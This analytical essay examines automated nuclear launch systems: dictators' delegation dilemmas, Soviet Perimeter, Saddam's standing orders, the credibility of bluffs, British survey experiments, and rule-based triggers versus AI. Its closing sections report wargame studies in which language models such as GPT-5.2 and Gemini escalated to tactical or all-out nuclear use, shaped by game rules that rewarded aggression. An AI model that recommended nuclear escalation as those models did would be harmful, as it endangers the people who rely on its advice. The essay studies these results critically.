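The known responses are therefore more missiles, better hiding places, stricter rules on phones and clearer lines of succession. But governments would probably keep an automated launch system secret for some time. Perimeter had been in service for more than eight years before Blair described it in the New York Times. Apart from Soleimani's killing, the Iranian and Pakistani cases that might have prompted a new system all happened within the last 18 months.

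## Would a personal dictator hand launch authority to a machine?

A personalist regime is a dictatorship in which one leader, not a party or army, controls major decisions and appointments. North Korea under Kim Jong Un is the clearest case among the nuclear-armed states. Such leaders may fear their own generals as much as a foreign attack. A leader who fears a decapitation strike has reason to let someone else launch if he dies, but if he also fears a coup, he has reason to keep that power to himself. A dead-hand system seems to address both fears because it could retaliate after the leader's death without giving any general the power to fire beforehand.

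### Assertive and delegative control

Feaver calls nuclear command assertive when it prioritises preventing unauthorised use, and delegative when it prioritises making sure forces can fire when needed. Leaders with assertive control might keep the unlocking codes themselves and store warheads away from missiles, whereas under delegative control officers hold complete weapons and may have authority to fire them.

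In the early 1990s Feaver argued that two pressures largely determine how a new nuclear state controls its weapons. Having little time to respond to an attack favours delegative control, while distrust between political leaders and the military favours assertive control. The political scientist Vipin Narang ranked similar pressures in the 2014 book *Nuclear Strategy in the Modern Era*. In Narang's account, a state that faces a conventionally stronger neighbour and has no reliable ally will threaten to use nuclear weapons early, as Pakistan does. That threat requires officers in the field to have usable weapons, even if political leaders distrust them. Distrust determines the form of control only when the state has no such neighbour.

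If Narang is right, a badly threatened dictator should delegate to officers despite the danger of a coup. But both accounts are about dividing control between leaders and officers, and a machine would fit neither category neatly. A fully automatic system would be assertive towards the officers, who could not fire it early, but delegative in effect, because it would fire without the leader.

### The case for the machine

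Dictators already sacrifice military effectiveness to protect themselves against coups. They promote officers for loyalty instead of skill, and many split their forces into rival organisations that watch one another. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that automation could reduce this sacrifice. Robotic aircraft could let a few loyalists at a central post operate a larger force than a fighter squadron, whose pilots can turn their weapons on the palace. With nuclear weapons, the ruler also has to worry that soldiers who secretly oppose the regime will refuse to launch, and automation would reduce the number of people in a position to refuse.

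Horowitz and colleagues suggest that a government might automate its nuclear forces so that "a small number of trusted agents" can keep control, and that this could especially appeal to a regime that fears a coup or interference by its military elite. Pre-delegation, by contrast, gives generals both the weapons and a legal claim to use them. A general with that authority could blackmail the ruler, use it against rivals in the struggle after the ruler's death, or decline to retaliate.

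A machine might even deter a coup. If generals believed that killing the ruler would set off a nuclear war, they would have a strong reason to keep him alive.

Most of these arguments, however, support a machine that obeys the ruler rather than one that decides in his place. A dictator who fears disobedient crews can replace them with launchers that fire automatically on a coded order, and still decide himself whether to launch. Chinese policy seems to follow this pattern. According to AI Frontiers, China's whole approach to military AI reflects a wish to steer operations from Beijing, and its leaders want machines that follow orders. Only the fear of a decapitation strike gives a ruler a reason to let software act after his death.

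### The case against

Horowitz accepts that autocrats may at first resist automation because they want to centralise the use of force, but expects them to adopt it eventually because they distrust their own people. This may underestimate how much a dead-hand system would require of a ruler. Because the system acts when the ruler is absent, he would have to signal regularly that he is still there, and those signals could reveal his location. Saddam Hussein told his American interrogators that he had used a telephone only twice since 1990, for fear that the United States would locate him. A ruler with those habits would have to choose between staying hidden and sending the signals the system needs.

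The ruler would also have to set the conditions for nuclear war in advance, and could not be sure of changing them later. Retaliation after his death would be no use to him, so the system would benefit him only if the prospect of retaliation deterred an attack while he was alive.

The people who build and maintain the system would know how to disable it, trigger it and imitate the ruler's signal, and the ruler would probably be unable to check their work. Trusting such people can go badly, as it did in Iraq. Saddam's son-in-law, Hussein Kamel, ran Iraq's secret weapons programmes for years. In January 1991, according to the Washington Institute, he told Saddam that all the chemical and biological weapons were ready. In August 1995 he defected to Jordan. Within ten days Iraq had admitted to UN inspectors that it had put biological agents into bombs and missile warheads, which it had denied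 earlier that month.

Technicians do not command troops, so they are less able than generals to seize the capital. A ruler could also divide the work so that nobody understood the whole system. But that would make faults harder to find, and personalist regimes already discourage people from reporting them. In *Regime Strategic Intent*, part of the 2004 report of the US-led Iraq Survey Group, a Republican Guard general says that any commander who spoke the truth "would lose his head". The same document reports that in 2001 Saddam asked his minister for military industry whether he had any programmes that Saddam did not know about. The minister assumed the question was a test. Subordinates this frightened would probably tell a ruler that his launch system worked even if it had faults.

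### Three ways for a leader to go silent

The ruler therefore has three options, all of them risky. Keeping sole authority leaves the arsenal vulnerable to a decapitation strike, delegating to officers risks disloyalty, and delegating to a machine risks malfunction. A leader might also drop out of contact for reasons other than foreign attack.

| | Coup | Natural death | Communications failure |
|---|---|---|---|
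| Sole authority | Plotters who seize the leader may also get the codes | Nobody can order a launch until a successor takes over | No retaliation, even if an attack is under way |
| Officers | They may join the plot, with weapons in hand | They can find out what happened | They may suspect an attack, but can look for other evidence |
| Fully automatic system | It may treat a captured leader as a dead one | It may treat a missed signal as an assassination | It may treat a broken link as an attack |

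The Soviet Union came close to the first situation in August 1991. Plotters held President Mikhail Gorbachev at his holiday home in Crimea for about three days and cut his telephones and the link to his nuclear briefcase. Perimeter had been in service for six years, but nothing suggests it responded. It was presumably switched off, and the General Staff's lines still worked. A system that depended on signals from Gorbachev alone would have received none.

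Natural deaths can be just as confusing in a personalist regime, because the staff may be afraid to check on the ruler. When Joseph Stalin had a stroke on 1 March 1953, his guards did not dare enter his room until late that evening. North Korea took two days to announce the death of Kim Jong Il in 2011. An automatic system could wait longer before acting, but that would give an attacker more time to destroy it. Aides could be given a way to send the signal for a sick ruler, but then anyone planning a coup would want to recruit them.

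Suppose, for illustration, that in a given year a ruler has a 0.1% chance of dying in a foreign attack, a 2% chance of losing contact in a coup, a 3% chance of dying or collapsing from natural causes, and a 10% chance of a serious communications failure. An attack would then cause only about one silence in 150, so a system that launched on silence alone would almost always launch in error.

Requiring signs of a nuclear explosion as well would cut the yearly chance of a mistaken launch from 15% to 0.015% if the sensors wrongly reported an explosion in one of every thousand harmless silences. But the system would then ignore a conventional strike like the one that killed Ali Khamenei. Keeping the system off until a crisis would also reduce the risk, though coups and communications failures are more likely in a crisis.

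A semi-automatic system, which Perimeter probably is, eases the trilemma because the officers and the machine each limit the damage the other can do. This may be the most attractive way to delegate for a ruler who fears both his generals and software. He would still have to trust the people who build the system and the officers who staff its bunker.

### Saddam Hussein's standing orders

Saddam Hussein faced a version of this choice with chemical and biological weapons. He reportedly gave launch authority to officers in advance, even though he had fears that should make a machine attractive. The Washington Institute reports that he believed Washington had wanted to topple him since the late 1970s. Wafiq al-Samarrai, who had led Iraqi military intelligence, told PBS that Saddam's psychology was "built on suspicion".

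Reports of the order differ on what would have triggered it. Los Angeles Times' *Iraq Said to Have Standing Orders for Attack on Israel* quotes Iraqi media from April 1990, in which Saddam announced an "advance order to hit back", even without word from a top commander, if Israel bombed any Iraqi base or city. He had already threatened to answer an Israeli attack with chemical weapons. A file on GulfLINK (1995), the Pentagon's archive of declassified Gulf War documents, reports a narrower condition, with Saddam saying that missile and air base commanders could launch chemical weapons at Israel after an Israeli nuclear or chemical attack on Iraq or another Arab country. After the war, Iraqi officials told the United Nations Special Commission, which was overseeing Iraq's disarmament, that officers could have launched chemical and biological warheads if nuclear weapons had hit Baghdad, an arrangement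 close to a dead-hand system made up entirely of people.

Iraq later said it had deployed 25 missile warheads and 166 bombs filled with biological agents at four sites in early January 1991 and left them there throughout the war. It fired 43 missiles at Israeli cities, none of them with chemical or biological warheads.

Other evidence suggests that Saddam kept tight personal control. Daily Alert, summarising the Iraq Survey Group's report, says that he controlled the biological arsenal himself and chose its targets at a meeting in early January 1991, with Tel Aviv as the priority. The two accounts are compatible, because Saddam could have made every ordinary decision himself and delegated authority to be used only if Baghdad was destroyed.

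We should still be cautious about the order. Saddam's statements in 1990 were public threats, and he had good reason to exaggerate. In 1995 Iraq had a motive to present its weapons as a last resort, and the Commission noted that their deployment also fitted a plan for surprise attack. *Deterrence in the Gulf War* (Golov 2013) used captured Iraqi records and concluded that Saddam planned to use unconventional weapons against Israel under certain conditions, which never arose. But Saddam had told his staff not to write down anything about these weapons, and he later appointed a committee to erase any existing records. Nobody has published an order that reached a missile commander.

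If the order was real, it supports Narang's ranking, because the foreign threat outweighed Saddam's distrust of his officers. It is also mildly reassuring that those officers fired no chemical or biological warheads during weeks of bombing that badly damaged Iraq's communications. A machine set to fire when it lost contact with Baghdad might have fired them. However, there is no sign that Saddam considered such a machine, so Iraq is not an example of a dictator turning one down. Crews also had to fuel his missiles by hand before launch.

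### Soviet marshals and Kim's command

A group of senior party leaders, rather than a personal dictator, governed the Soviet Union when it built Perimeter, which by most accounts left the final launch decision to officers. The state could survive the loss of any one leader. Three general secretaries died of illness between November 1982 and March 1985, the last of them two months after Perimeter entered service. Perimeter reportedly checks for contact with the General Staff, so one leader's death would not be mistaken for an attack.

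A dictator who fears the General Staff could not easily copy this system. If a working military headquarters is enough to prevent a launch, the system would not deter generals from overthrowing him. If only his own signal can prevent one, an illness that stops him from sending it could start a war.

Soviet officers were able to block the automatic trigger, according to Surikov. But Samarrai said that Saddam's suspicion made Iraq's other leaders reluctant to put any proposals to him. In a regime like that, an officer who thought an automatic trigger was dangerous might well keep quiet.

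Kim's case is the most relevant, and so far he has provided for delegation to people rather than a machine. Article 89 of the 2026 constitution lets him delegate nuclear authority to a military command, which 38 North infers is subordinate to the State Affairs Commission that he chairs. The constitution also removes parliament's power to dismiss him as chairman and lets him dismiss senior officials when parliament is not sitting. These changes increase his power over anyone to whom he might delegate. He can also wait to delegate until he thinks a crisis requires it, which shortens the time in which a disloyal commander could misuse the authority.

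Iraq, North Korea and the Soviet Union all appear to have relied on people, which counts against the idea that fear of a coup drives dictators to give software the final decision. But Iraq and North Korea had no known automated system to choose, and the Soviet Union was not ruled by a personal dictator. Secrecy also makes the evidence less reliable, since a ruler gains from announcing a loyal human deputy and may gain from hiding an automated system. The automatic clause in North Korea's 2022 law could be carried out by either. If North Korea acquires the sensors and command rockets that an automated system needs, Kim will be the first known personal dictator with a real choice between the two.

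## Can a threat of automatic launch be believed, and can it be a bluff?

A launch machine deters only an enemy who thinks it may exist. Leaders could use one to deter attacks on their own country, but also to hold territory they had seized from a neighbour, by announcing that their missiles would fire automatically if anyone intervened. In either case, a government could try to make its enemies believe in a machine it had not built.

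### Winning by giving up a choice

Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, explained how a negotiator can gain by giving up options. In one example, a buyer would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants to pay $16,000. The seller knows this, so the buyer gains nothing by calling $16,000 his limit. But if the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third person that he will pay no more than $16,000 or forfeit $5,000, any higher price would cost him more than the house is worth to him. The seller then has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale. Schelling later illustrated the same idea with two drivers speeding towards each other, one of whom throws his steering wheel out of the car, so that the other has to swerve to avoid a crash.

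Nuclear threats can be hard to believe. Attacking an enemy that can retaliate would be close to suicide, so the enemy may assume that the leader will back down. Pre-delegation, high alert and public threats all raise the risk of a launch, but a person still has to decide to fire. An automatic launch system seems to remove that person. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) quotes the political scientist Dan Reiter, who writes that "a computer is untroubled if an action is genocidal or suicidal".

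The commitment is imperfect because people design the system, switch it on and may be able to override it. Schelling noticed a similar weakness in the house buyer's bet, since the seller could pay the third person to cancel it. If the system has an off switch, an enemy can refuse to back down and demand that the leader use it, and the leader has as much reason to avoid nuclear war as before. Leaving out the switch would solve this problem, but then nobody could stop a launch after a false alarm.

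Both sides might also commit at the same time. Schelling imagined a buyer and a seller who each mail a binding final offer before the other's letter arrives. If the offers are incompatible, the sale falls through. Similarly, two automatic launch systems with incompatible conditions could start a nuclear war.

### Why nobody can inspect the machine

Schelling called a commitment that the other side cannot see and understand "a needless surrender of flexibility". In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of a 1966 book, he wrote of an American promise to fight for allies that "saying so, unfortunately, does not make it true", and that even when it is true, people do not always believe it.

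An enemy can't see software the way a driver in a game of chicken can see the other driver throw a steering wheel out of the car. Schwartz and Horowitz think states are highly unlikely to share the source code of a launch system, because an enemy might find a weakness in it. Even with a complete copy, inspectors would need to know whether the same code was running in the bunker, whether it was connected to real missiles and whether there was a hidden off switch. An inspection thorough enough to answer those questions would show the enemy which sensors to blind and which cables to cut.

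A state can claim to have an automatic launch system without building one, and so try to deter its enemies without risking an accidental launch. Enemies know that this bluff is tempting, so they have reason to doubt true claims too. A state that does build the system may therefore take on the risk of an accidental launch without gaining any deterrence.

A government has other ways to make its claim more believable. It could test the system in front of foreign satellites, although a test would show only that the system can fire, not that it is switched on today. It could also announce the system publicly, so that its leader would lose face by backing down, or send a private warning. The enemy's spies might confirm the claim. The claim is also more plausible if the leader is losing a war or distrusts the army, because such a leader has more reason to want an automatic system.

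A recent investigation of Perimeter, Russia's "Dead Hand" system, shows how much can stay hidden. The Insider's *Times report says Russia reactivated its “Dead Hand” nuclear retaliation system* (2026) reports that The Sunday Times, the Danish group Danwatch and the Dossier Center examined about 2.5 million Russian documents and public records. They traced the expansion of a command complex inside Mount Kosvinsky Kamen in the Urals, including some 20,000 tonnes of steel and at least 24 underground chambers. They also found a 2026 publication in which a retired major general, V. G. Khalin, said the site had the "technical capability to carry out an automatic retaliatory strike". The investigators concluded that Russia had revived Perimeter. Podvig replied that Russia had never deactivated anything, and that Perimeter has no automatic response.

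In Khalin's phrase, "automatic" could describe the decision to launch or only the silo missiles' response to a command rocket. According to BFM.ru's *The Times* (2026), a Russian report on the investigation, the newspaper conceded that it could not confirm what individual parts of the site were for. Outsiders could see the structures but could not find out whether an officer or a program makes the final decision.

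### The Estonia experiments

Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether people find an automated nuclear threat more convincing than an ordinary one. They ran three survey experiments in Britain, two with members of the public and one with Members of Parliament.

Everyone read a scenario set in 2030, in which the war in Ukraine is over, Putin is still in power and Russia has invaded Estonia. Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at NATO targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his troops in Estonia. In the ordinary version, people keep control of the launch. In the automated version, Putin also announces that Russia's AI systems will launch by themselves if its early-warning systems detect NATO missiles or strike aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence agencies confirm that Putin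 has given the order. In the automated version, they also confirm that the system is on.

In the first survey, respondents also read that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. The researchers dropped that sentence from the other two surveys because a real system might have an override, and the strong wording could have inflated the effect. They compared members of the public who had read different versions, but they had so few MPs that they showed each MP both versions in random order.

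| Effect of automating the threat | Public, September 2023 (800 people) | Public, February 2024 (about 1,060) | MPs, October 2024 (117) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that Russia would launch if NATO crossed the line | 12.3 points higher (p < 0.001) | Significantly higher | No significant difference, about 39% in both versions |
| Support for crossing the line | Lower (p < 0.05) | Lower, but not significantly | About 9 points lower (p ≈ 0.02) |
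| Belief that Russia would launch by mistake | More than 13 points higher | Significantly higher | No significant difference |

The p-value is the chance of seeing a gap at least this large if automation made no difference. In their War on the Rocks article, Schwartz and Horowitz put the rise in the public's belief at over 13 points, not 12.3. They mention a survey of more than 1,000 citizens, so the higher figure may come from the second survey.

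In the first survey, 20% of people strongly opposed crossing Putin's line when the threat was automated, compared with 10.9% when it was not. But 42% to 47% supported crossing it. Automation did not make people significantly more afraid of Russia, more willing to spend on defence or more opposed to nuclear disarmament. The researchers had expected all three reactions, which would have hurt Russia in the long term.

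The MPs' answers are harder to interpret. They were less willing to defend Estonia when the threat was automated, yet they did not think Russia was any more likely to carry it out. Schwartz and Horowitz offer two explanations. The MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates, since nobody can bargain with a computer, and so preferred to avoid the worst outcome. Or they may have thought that an unprecedented machine would give them a better excuse to offer voters for backing down.

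Chance is a third possibility, since nine points in a group of 117 is about ten people. The researchers also compared the MPs' answers to three questions, and a strict correction for this would raise the p-value from 0.02 to 0.06, just above the usual limit of 0.05. The second public survey did not find a significant effect on support for crossing the line either. The firmest result, the rise in belief among the public, did not appear among the politicians.

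*Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), an earlier version of the study, also reports how participants responded to a vaguer warning from Putin, which they read before either nuclear threat and which did not mention nuclear weapons. Making the threat explicit raised the MPs' estimate of the chance of launch by about 3.6 points, and automating it added only about 0.6. Russia could therefore have got most of this small increase by making an explicit nuclear threat without automating it.

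### What a survey can say about a crisis

No country is known to have used an automated launch system to coerce another, so we can't answer the question from history. An experiment can isolate the effect of automation, because the two versions of its story differ only in whether the launch is automated. But reading a paragraph is very different from deciding within hours whether to risk losing London, and most MPs would not be the ones deciding.

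Schwartz and Horowitz reply that leaders pay attention to public opinion, and that a review of 162 paired experiments found that elites generally respond the same way as the public. But in their own study, the MPs differed from the public on two of the three questions in the table.

The bigger limitation is that the story rules out a bluff. Participants learn from intelligence agencies that the machine is real and switched on, whereas a real government would have to work this out from fragments of evidence like those from Mount Kosvinsky Kamen. The experiment tests whether a confirmed machine makes a threat more believable, and the researchers leave to future work whether anyone would believe in an unconfirmed one.

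Even with confirmation, the MPs on average put the chance of a launch at about 39% if the line were crossed, though a system that worked as described would make a launch almost certain. They may have doubted the intelligence, expected Putin to switch the system off at the last moment or thought it would fail. The survey did not ask whether NATO should try to disable the system first, which a real government would surely consider.

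### How little belief is enough

An enemy does not have to be convinced that the machine is real. Let b be its belief, as a probability, that the machine exists and is on. Suppose a real machine would fire 90% of the time if the enemy crossed the line, and a human leader would fire only 5% of the time. The expected risk of a launch is then

b · 0.9 + (1 − b) · 0.05

| Belief that the machine is real (b) | Expected risk of launch |
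|---|---|
| 0% | 5% |
| 1% | 5.9% |
| 10% | 13.5% |
| 50% | 47.5% |
| 100% | 90% |

If the enemy thinks there is only a 10% chance that the threat is real, the risk it sees rises from 5% to 13.5%. Whether that is enough to deter it depends on what it stands to lose. If it would back down once the risk passed 10%, about a 6% chance that the threat is real would be enough. If it would accept any risk up to 50%, that chance would have to be about 53%.

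The effect is large here because the human threat was weak. Suppose instead that a state threatens to retaliate after a nuclear attack, and the enemy already thinks there is a 50% chance that the state's surviving officers would fire. If the enemy also saw a 10% chance that launch was automated, the risk of retaliation would rise only to 54%. A doubtful claim of automation therefore adds the most credibility to threats that nobody would otherwise believe, such as a threat to start a nuclear war over conquered territory. It adds less when retaliation is already plausible, unless the enemy expects a decapitation strike to prevent that retaliation.

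The 90% figure is an assumption, and the survey results suggest that people may not think this way. If a confirmed machine raises the public's estimate by 12.3 points, and the effect grows in proportion to belief, then a 10% belief that the machine exists would raise it by only about 1.2 points. Among the MPs, even certainty that it exists would raise the estimate by almost nothing.

Frequent bluffing also lowers b. Suppose the enemy thinks there is a 2% chance that a state has built the machine. It expects a state with a machine to announce it 80% of the time, and a state without one to claim to have one 20% of the time. An announcement then raises b to about 7.5%. If the enemy expected both kinds of state to make the announcement equally often, it would learn nothing from it and b would stay at 2%.

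### Declared or secret, real or absent

A state can declare an automatic launch system or stay silent about it, and in either case it may or may not have one.

| | The machine exists | There is no machine |
|---|---|---|
| **Declared** | The enemy can take it into account, and the accident risk is real. There is no confirmed case of a fully automatic system. Russia has acknowledged Perimeter, which is probably semi-automatic. | The state is bluffing. There is no proven case. North Korea's law on automatic retaliation comes closest, but a standing order could fulfil it. |
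| **Secret** | The state bears the danger without the credit. Perimeter, in its first years, is the nearest case. | There is neither danger nor credit. This is probably the position of most nuclear states. The United States, China, Britain and France have all made some public commitment to human control. |

These examples are uncertain because outsiders rarely know which column a state belongs in, and a government may prefer to keep them unsure. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that a state could hint that it has an automatic launch system without announcing one, much as the United States leaves unclear whether it would defend Taiwan. A hint still makes the enemy wonder whether the system exists, and the leader loses less face if nothing happens.

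### Medvedev's joke and Trump's submarines

In late July 2025 Trump shortened his deadline for Putin to agree to a ceasefire in Ukraine. Medvedev, deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, replied that each new ultimatum was a step towards war with the United States. Meduza's *‘A step towards war’* (2025) recounts that they traded insults until 31 July, when Medvedev advised Trump to remember how dangerous "the fabled 'Dead Hand' can be". TASS's *Medvedev reminds Trump about dangers of ‘walking dead’* (2025) translates the same phrase as a dead hand that "doesn't exist in nature". Medvedev had invoked the machine and joked in the same sentence that it was imaginary, and he added a laughing emoji.

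The next day Trump announced that he had ordered two nuclear submarines to "the appropriate regions", in case the statements were more than words. The US Navy and the Pentagon would not comment on whether any submarine had moved, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Trump deploys two nuclear submarines* (2025). CSIS's *Trump Moves “Nuclear” Subs* judged that they were almost certainly attack submarines, which are nuclear-powered but carry no nuclear weapons, and that they must already have been at sea in the region. It also judged that the announcement left the nuclear balance unchanged.

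The Kremlin played the episode down. *Russia warns against 'nuclear rhetoric' amid Trump row* (Shelton, 2025) reports that the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said everyone should be "very, very cautious with nuclear rhetoric" and that American submarines were always on alert anyway. In September, according to TASS, Trump told a meeting of senior officers that he had moved "a submarine or two". The Daily Beast's *Putin ally mocks Trump after being targeted in his bizarre generals rant* reports that Medvedev answered with a saying about how hard it is to find a black cat in a dark room, "especially if it's not there". Trump and Medvedev had each hinted at a hidden weapon that the other side could not easily check.

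Trump responded "just in case," which required only partial belief in the threat. But the episode is weak evidence about automation in particular. Trump later said he had acted because of the mention of nuclear weapons, and CSIS thinks he also wanted to strengthen his position in the talks on Ukraine. The remark also won Russia no visible concession. Four days later, Trump was still threatening sanctions if the fighting did not stop by that Friday.

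Medvedev has since made a threat that relies on human judgement instead. In November 2026 he wrote that Russia could be obliged to use nuclear weapons in some situations, but that Putin would "carefully weigh the consequences" first, according to Cole (2026), in *What happened to Putin's six nuclear super weapons?*. This leaves Putin free to decide against a launch. Cole also notes reports of technical problems and delays with some of the weapons that Putin unveiled in 2018, which give Russia's enemies a reason to doubt its future announcements, including any about automatic launch.

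### How a bluff can still cause harm

A state that only pretends to have an automatic launch system avoids the risk of a malfunction, but an enemy that believes the bluff may still act on the fear of one. It may put its own forces on higher alert, or plan to destroy the bunkers and antennas it thinks the system uses at the start of a war. If those sites also carry the bluffing state's ordinary nuclear orders, the bluff has made a decapitation strike more likely.

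The bluff can also make a false alarm more convincing. Suppose an enemy puts the chance of a real launch on a given day in a crisis at 1 in 10,000, and its sensors have a 1 in 1,000 chance of raising a false alarm that day. If the sensors never miss a real launch, an alarm has about a 9% chance of being genuine. If the other side then claims to have an automatic system, and fear of a malfunction raises the enemy's estimate of a real launch to 5 in 10,000, the same alarm will seem to have about a 33% chance of being genuine, even though the sensors have not changed and the automatic system does not exist.

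If the enemy crosses the line despite the bluff, the leader has to choose between ordering a launch personally and admitting that the government lied about having the machine. Schwartz and Horowitz expect enemies to be more suspicious of a government after catching it in a lie. If that government later built a real machine, an enemy that remembered the bluff might cross the line and set it off.

A rival that believes a bluff about automatic launch may build a real automatic system in response. The bluffing government might also build one if its enemies were not taking the threat seriously. Schelling asked how a bargainer could persuade the other side of something false, and his answer was "make it true".

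## Does modern AI change the problem, or are the relevant machines rule-based?

A dead-hand system does not need modern AI. The Soviet Union put Perimeter into service in 1985, and engineers today could build a similar trigger from a few sensors and a short list of written rules. Modern AI probably matters more because it adds to the fear that makes such a system attractive. It may help a stronger state find a weaker one's missiles, submarines and leaders, or break into its communications.

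### Three different things under one label

Writers on AI and nuclear war often fail to distinguish between a rule-based trigger, a standing order to officers, and a language model that picks nuclear options in a wargame. Language models, such as those behind chatbots, are machine-learning software trained on huge amounts of text.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn that states might delegate launch decisions to AI, and cite Perimeter, the Soviet "dead hand" system, as a precedent. Perimeter is a fair precedent for a government's willingness to automate, but it is little evidence about AI, since it doesn't learn from data and probably leaves the final decision to officers. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, list autonomous drones, AI that locates hidden missiles and a wargame between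 chatbots under one heading, nuclear instability. They describe these as separate pathways, but the shared heading makes it easy to mistake evidence for one for evidence for the others. Some news reports called North Korea's law a "Dead Hand", although a standing order would satisfy the law without any automation.

An automatic trigger, an officer with a standing order and a language model would react differently to the same event. Suppose that, during a war, a conventional missile cuts every link between a capital and a missile base. A trigger that waits for a nuclear explosion, like Perimeter's, would not fire, but one that relied on lost contact alone would. The officer might fire too, or might first look for another radio. A language model asked for advice would write a fluent assessment, and might write a different one if asked again.

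### How little computing a trigger needs

A trigger might have three yes-or-no conditions: a leader has switched it on, sensors have detected a nuclear explosion, and all links to headquarters are down. These conditions can combine in eight ways, and the trigger should act only when all three are true. Engineers can test all eight combinations in an afternoon, and 1970s electronics could run the logic. But those tests can't show whether the three conditions really mean that the leaders are dead.

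The expensive parts of a dead-hand system are the sensors, the protected cables and radios, and the missiles kept ready for the signal. AI coding tools might help a small team write the software, but the software was never the main obstacle, so export limits on advanced chips would not stop a state from building one. Those limits make it harder to train and run large AI models. They might slow a state's work on AI for sorting radar data, although small models need far fewer chips than frontier AI.

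| Failure | Example | Systems most exposed | Main protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong or incomplete rules | The designers never considered a leader captured alive | Dead-hand triggers, standing orders | Careful review, and a person who can refuse |
| Sensor faults | A broken detector reports an explosion | Any system that relies on sensors | Independent sensors of different kinds |
| Poor generalisation | Software misjudges an event unlike its training data | Learned attack detectors | Tests on unfamiliar cases, though no real nuclear attack is available |
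| Manipulation of inputs | An enemy feeds in false signals | All of them, but learned systems can fail in ways their builders did not foresee | Isolated networks, and checks against other sources |
| Persuasive but mistaken advice | A well-written recommendation rests on a false assumption | Language models used as advisers | Analysts who reach their own view first |

These failures need different remedies. A ban on language models in nuclear command would not fix a badly written rule or a broken sensor. Rule-based errors are also easier to reproduce, because the same inputs give the same mistake every time. That helps engineers find the fault, but it also means that every copy of the system will make the same mistake when it receives those inputs.

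### Language models in nuclear wargames

Much of the recent alarm comes from experiments in which language models play national leaders. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) reports an early one, which used five models that are now long out of date. In each simulation, eight copies of one model each governed a fictional country for 14 turns, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from trade talks to nuclear attack.

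GPT-4 and Claude 2 never took nuclear action. Nuclear actions made up about 0.1% to 0.2% of all actions for GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat, and about 7% for GPT-4-Base, which had not been trained to follow instructions and avoid harm. One of GPT-4-Base's explanations for a nuclear attack read, "We have it! Let's use it." Rivera and colleagues presented their work as a proof of concept and did not claim to predict how a deployed system would behave.

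The experiment behind this year's headlines, Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), used newer models. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the Cold War superpowers, in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move and announced an intention. They then acted simultaneously, and the action did not have to match the announcement. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

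At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games, or 95%. King's College London's press release, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), gives the same figure for nuclear threats. The paper reports 95% for tactical use and also for games in which both sides made nuclear threats or displays, so readers can easily confuse the two.

All-out nuclear war was much rarer, occurring three times. Gemini chose it once. The other two times, GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action, but the game escalated it under a rule that randomly made some moves more aggressive to imitate accidents. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a forum critique, focuses on the design of that rule.

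The rules also rewarded escalation. The side that took the more aggressive action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two sides' actions, and enough territory won the game. No model ever chose one of the eight available concessions. Payne finds this alarming and suggests that training may have biased the models against conceding. But a concession would usually have lost territory, so the models may have avoided concessions in order to win.

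Two later experiments show how much the set-up matters. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 151 scenarios written by specialists, with no game to win, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation in a crisis or war, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2% of its answers, but recommended nuclear threats in 8% to 22%.

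*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested the other extreme, a game in which the enemy could not retaliate and launching always won. Four of the nine models launched in at least 83% of runs under every condition. Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched less often. When it was already winning, it launched in 40% of runs with an English prompt and in none with a Japanese one.

GPT-5.2 took part in all three of the 2026 experiments.

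| Experiment | What the model faced | How often GPT-5.2 chose nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Payne | A long contest in which the more aggressive side gained territory | 64% of its games |
| Touchent | One decision, with certain victory from launching and no retaliation | 93% to 100% of runs |
| Jensen and colleagues | One decision in a crisis, with no winner | Under 2% of answers |

A game gives a model many chances to use a weapon, which accounts for part of the difference. Over 16 turns, about the average length of Payne's games, a 6% chance per turn would produce a chance of nearly 64% of at least one use. Repeated chances can't explain the gap between the other two experiments, which each involved a single decision. Deadlines also mattered. In Payne's games, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons 17% of the time without a deadline and every time with one.

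These experiments do not show what a government would deploy. A military system would have its own instructions, documents and tools, and Jensen and colleagues warn that these could change a model's behaviour. Newer models have also replaced the ones tested. Payne himself says in Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) that "No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos". *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, from the London defence institute RUSI, builds on Payne's work and says that such abstract scenarios offer limited insight into real escalation.

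The experiments are better evidence about advice, which Payne says militaries already take from such models. In the escalation scenarios, models gave the same answer in all five runs of a question only 43% of the time. For 24% of the questions, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others, an inconsistency that an official who asked only once would not see.

The models' advice also varied by country. On average, they recommended nuclear threats or use in 31% of answers when advising North Korea, 20% for Pakistan and 10% for the United States. Jensen and colleagues point out that this may be strategically appropriate, since some states do rely on threats of early nuclear use. But the models may also have learned how outsiders expect North Korea to behave. If Pyongyang used one as an adviser, its recommendations might reflect those expectations.

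### Would any government let AI decide?

The political case against delegation is that leaders will not give up their most important decision. AI Frontiers adds two technical objections: no data exist on how to fight a nuclear war, and nobody has found a reliable way to stop an enemy from manipulating an AI system's inputs. It also predicts that voters would punish any leader who proposed delegation, citing a finding that only 3% of Americans think people should trust information from AI "almost all of the time".

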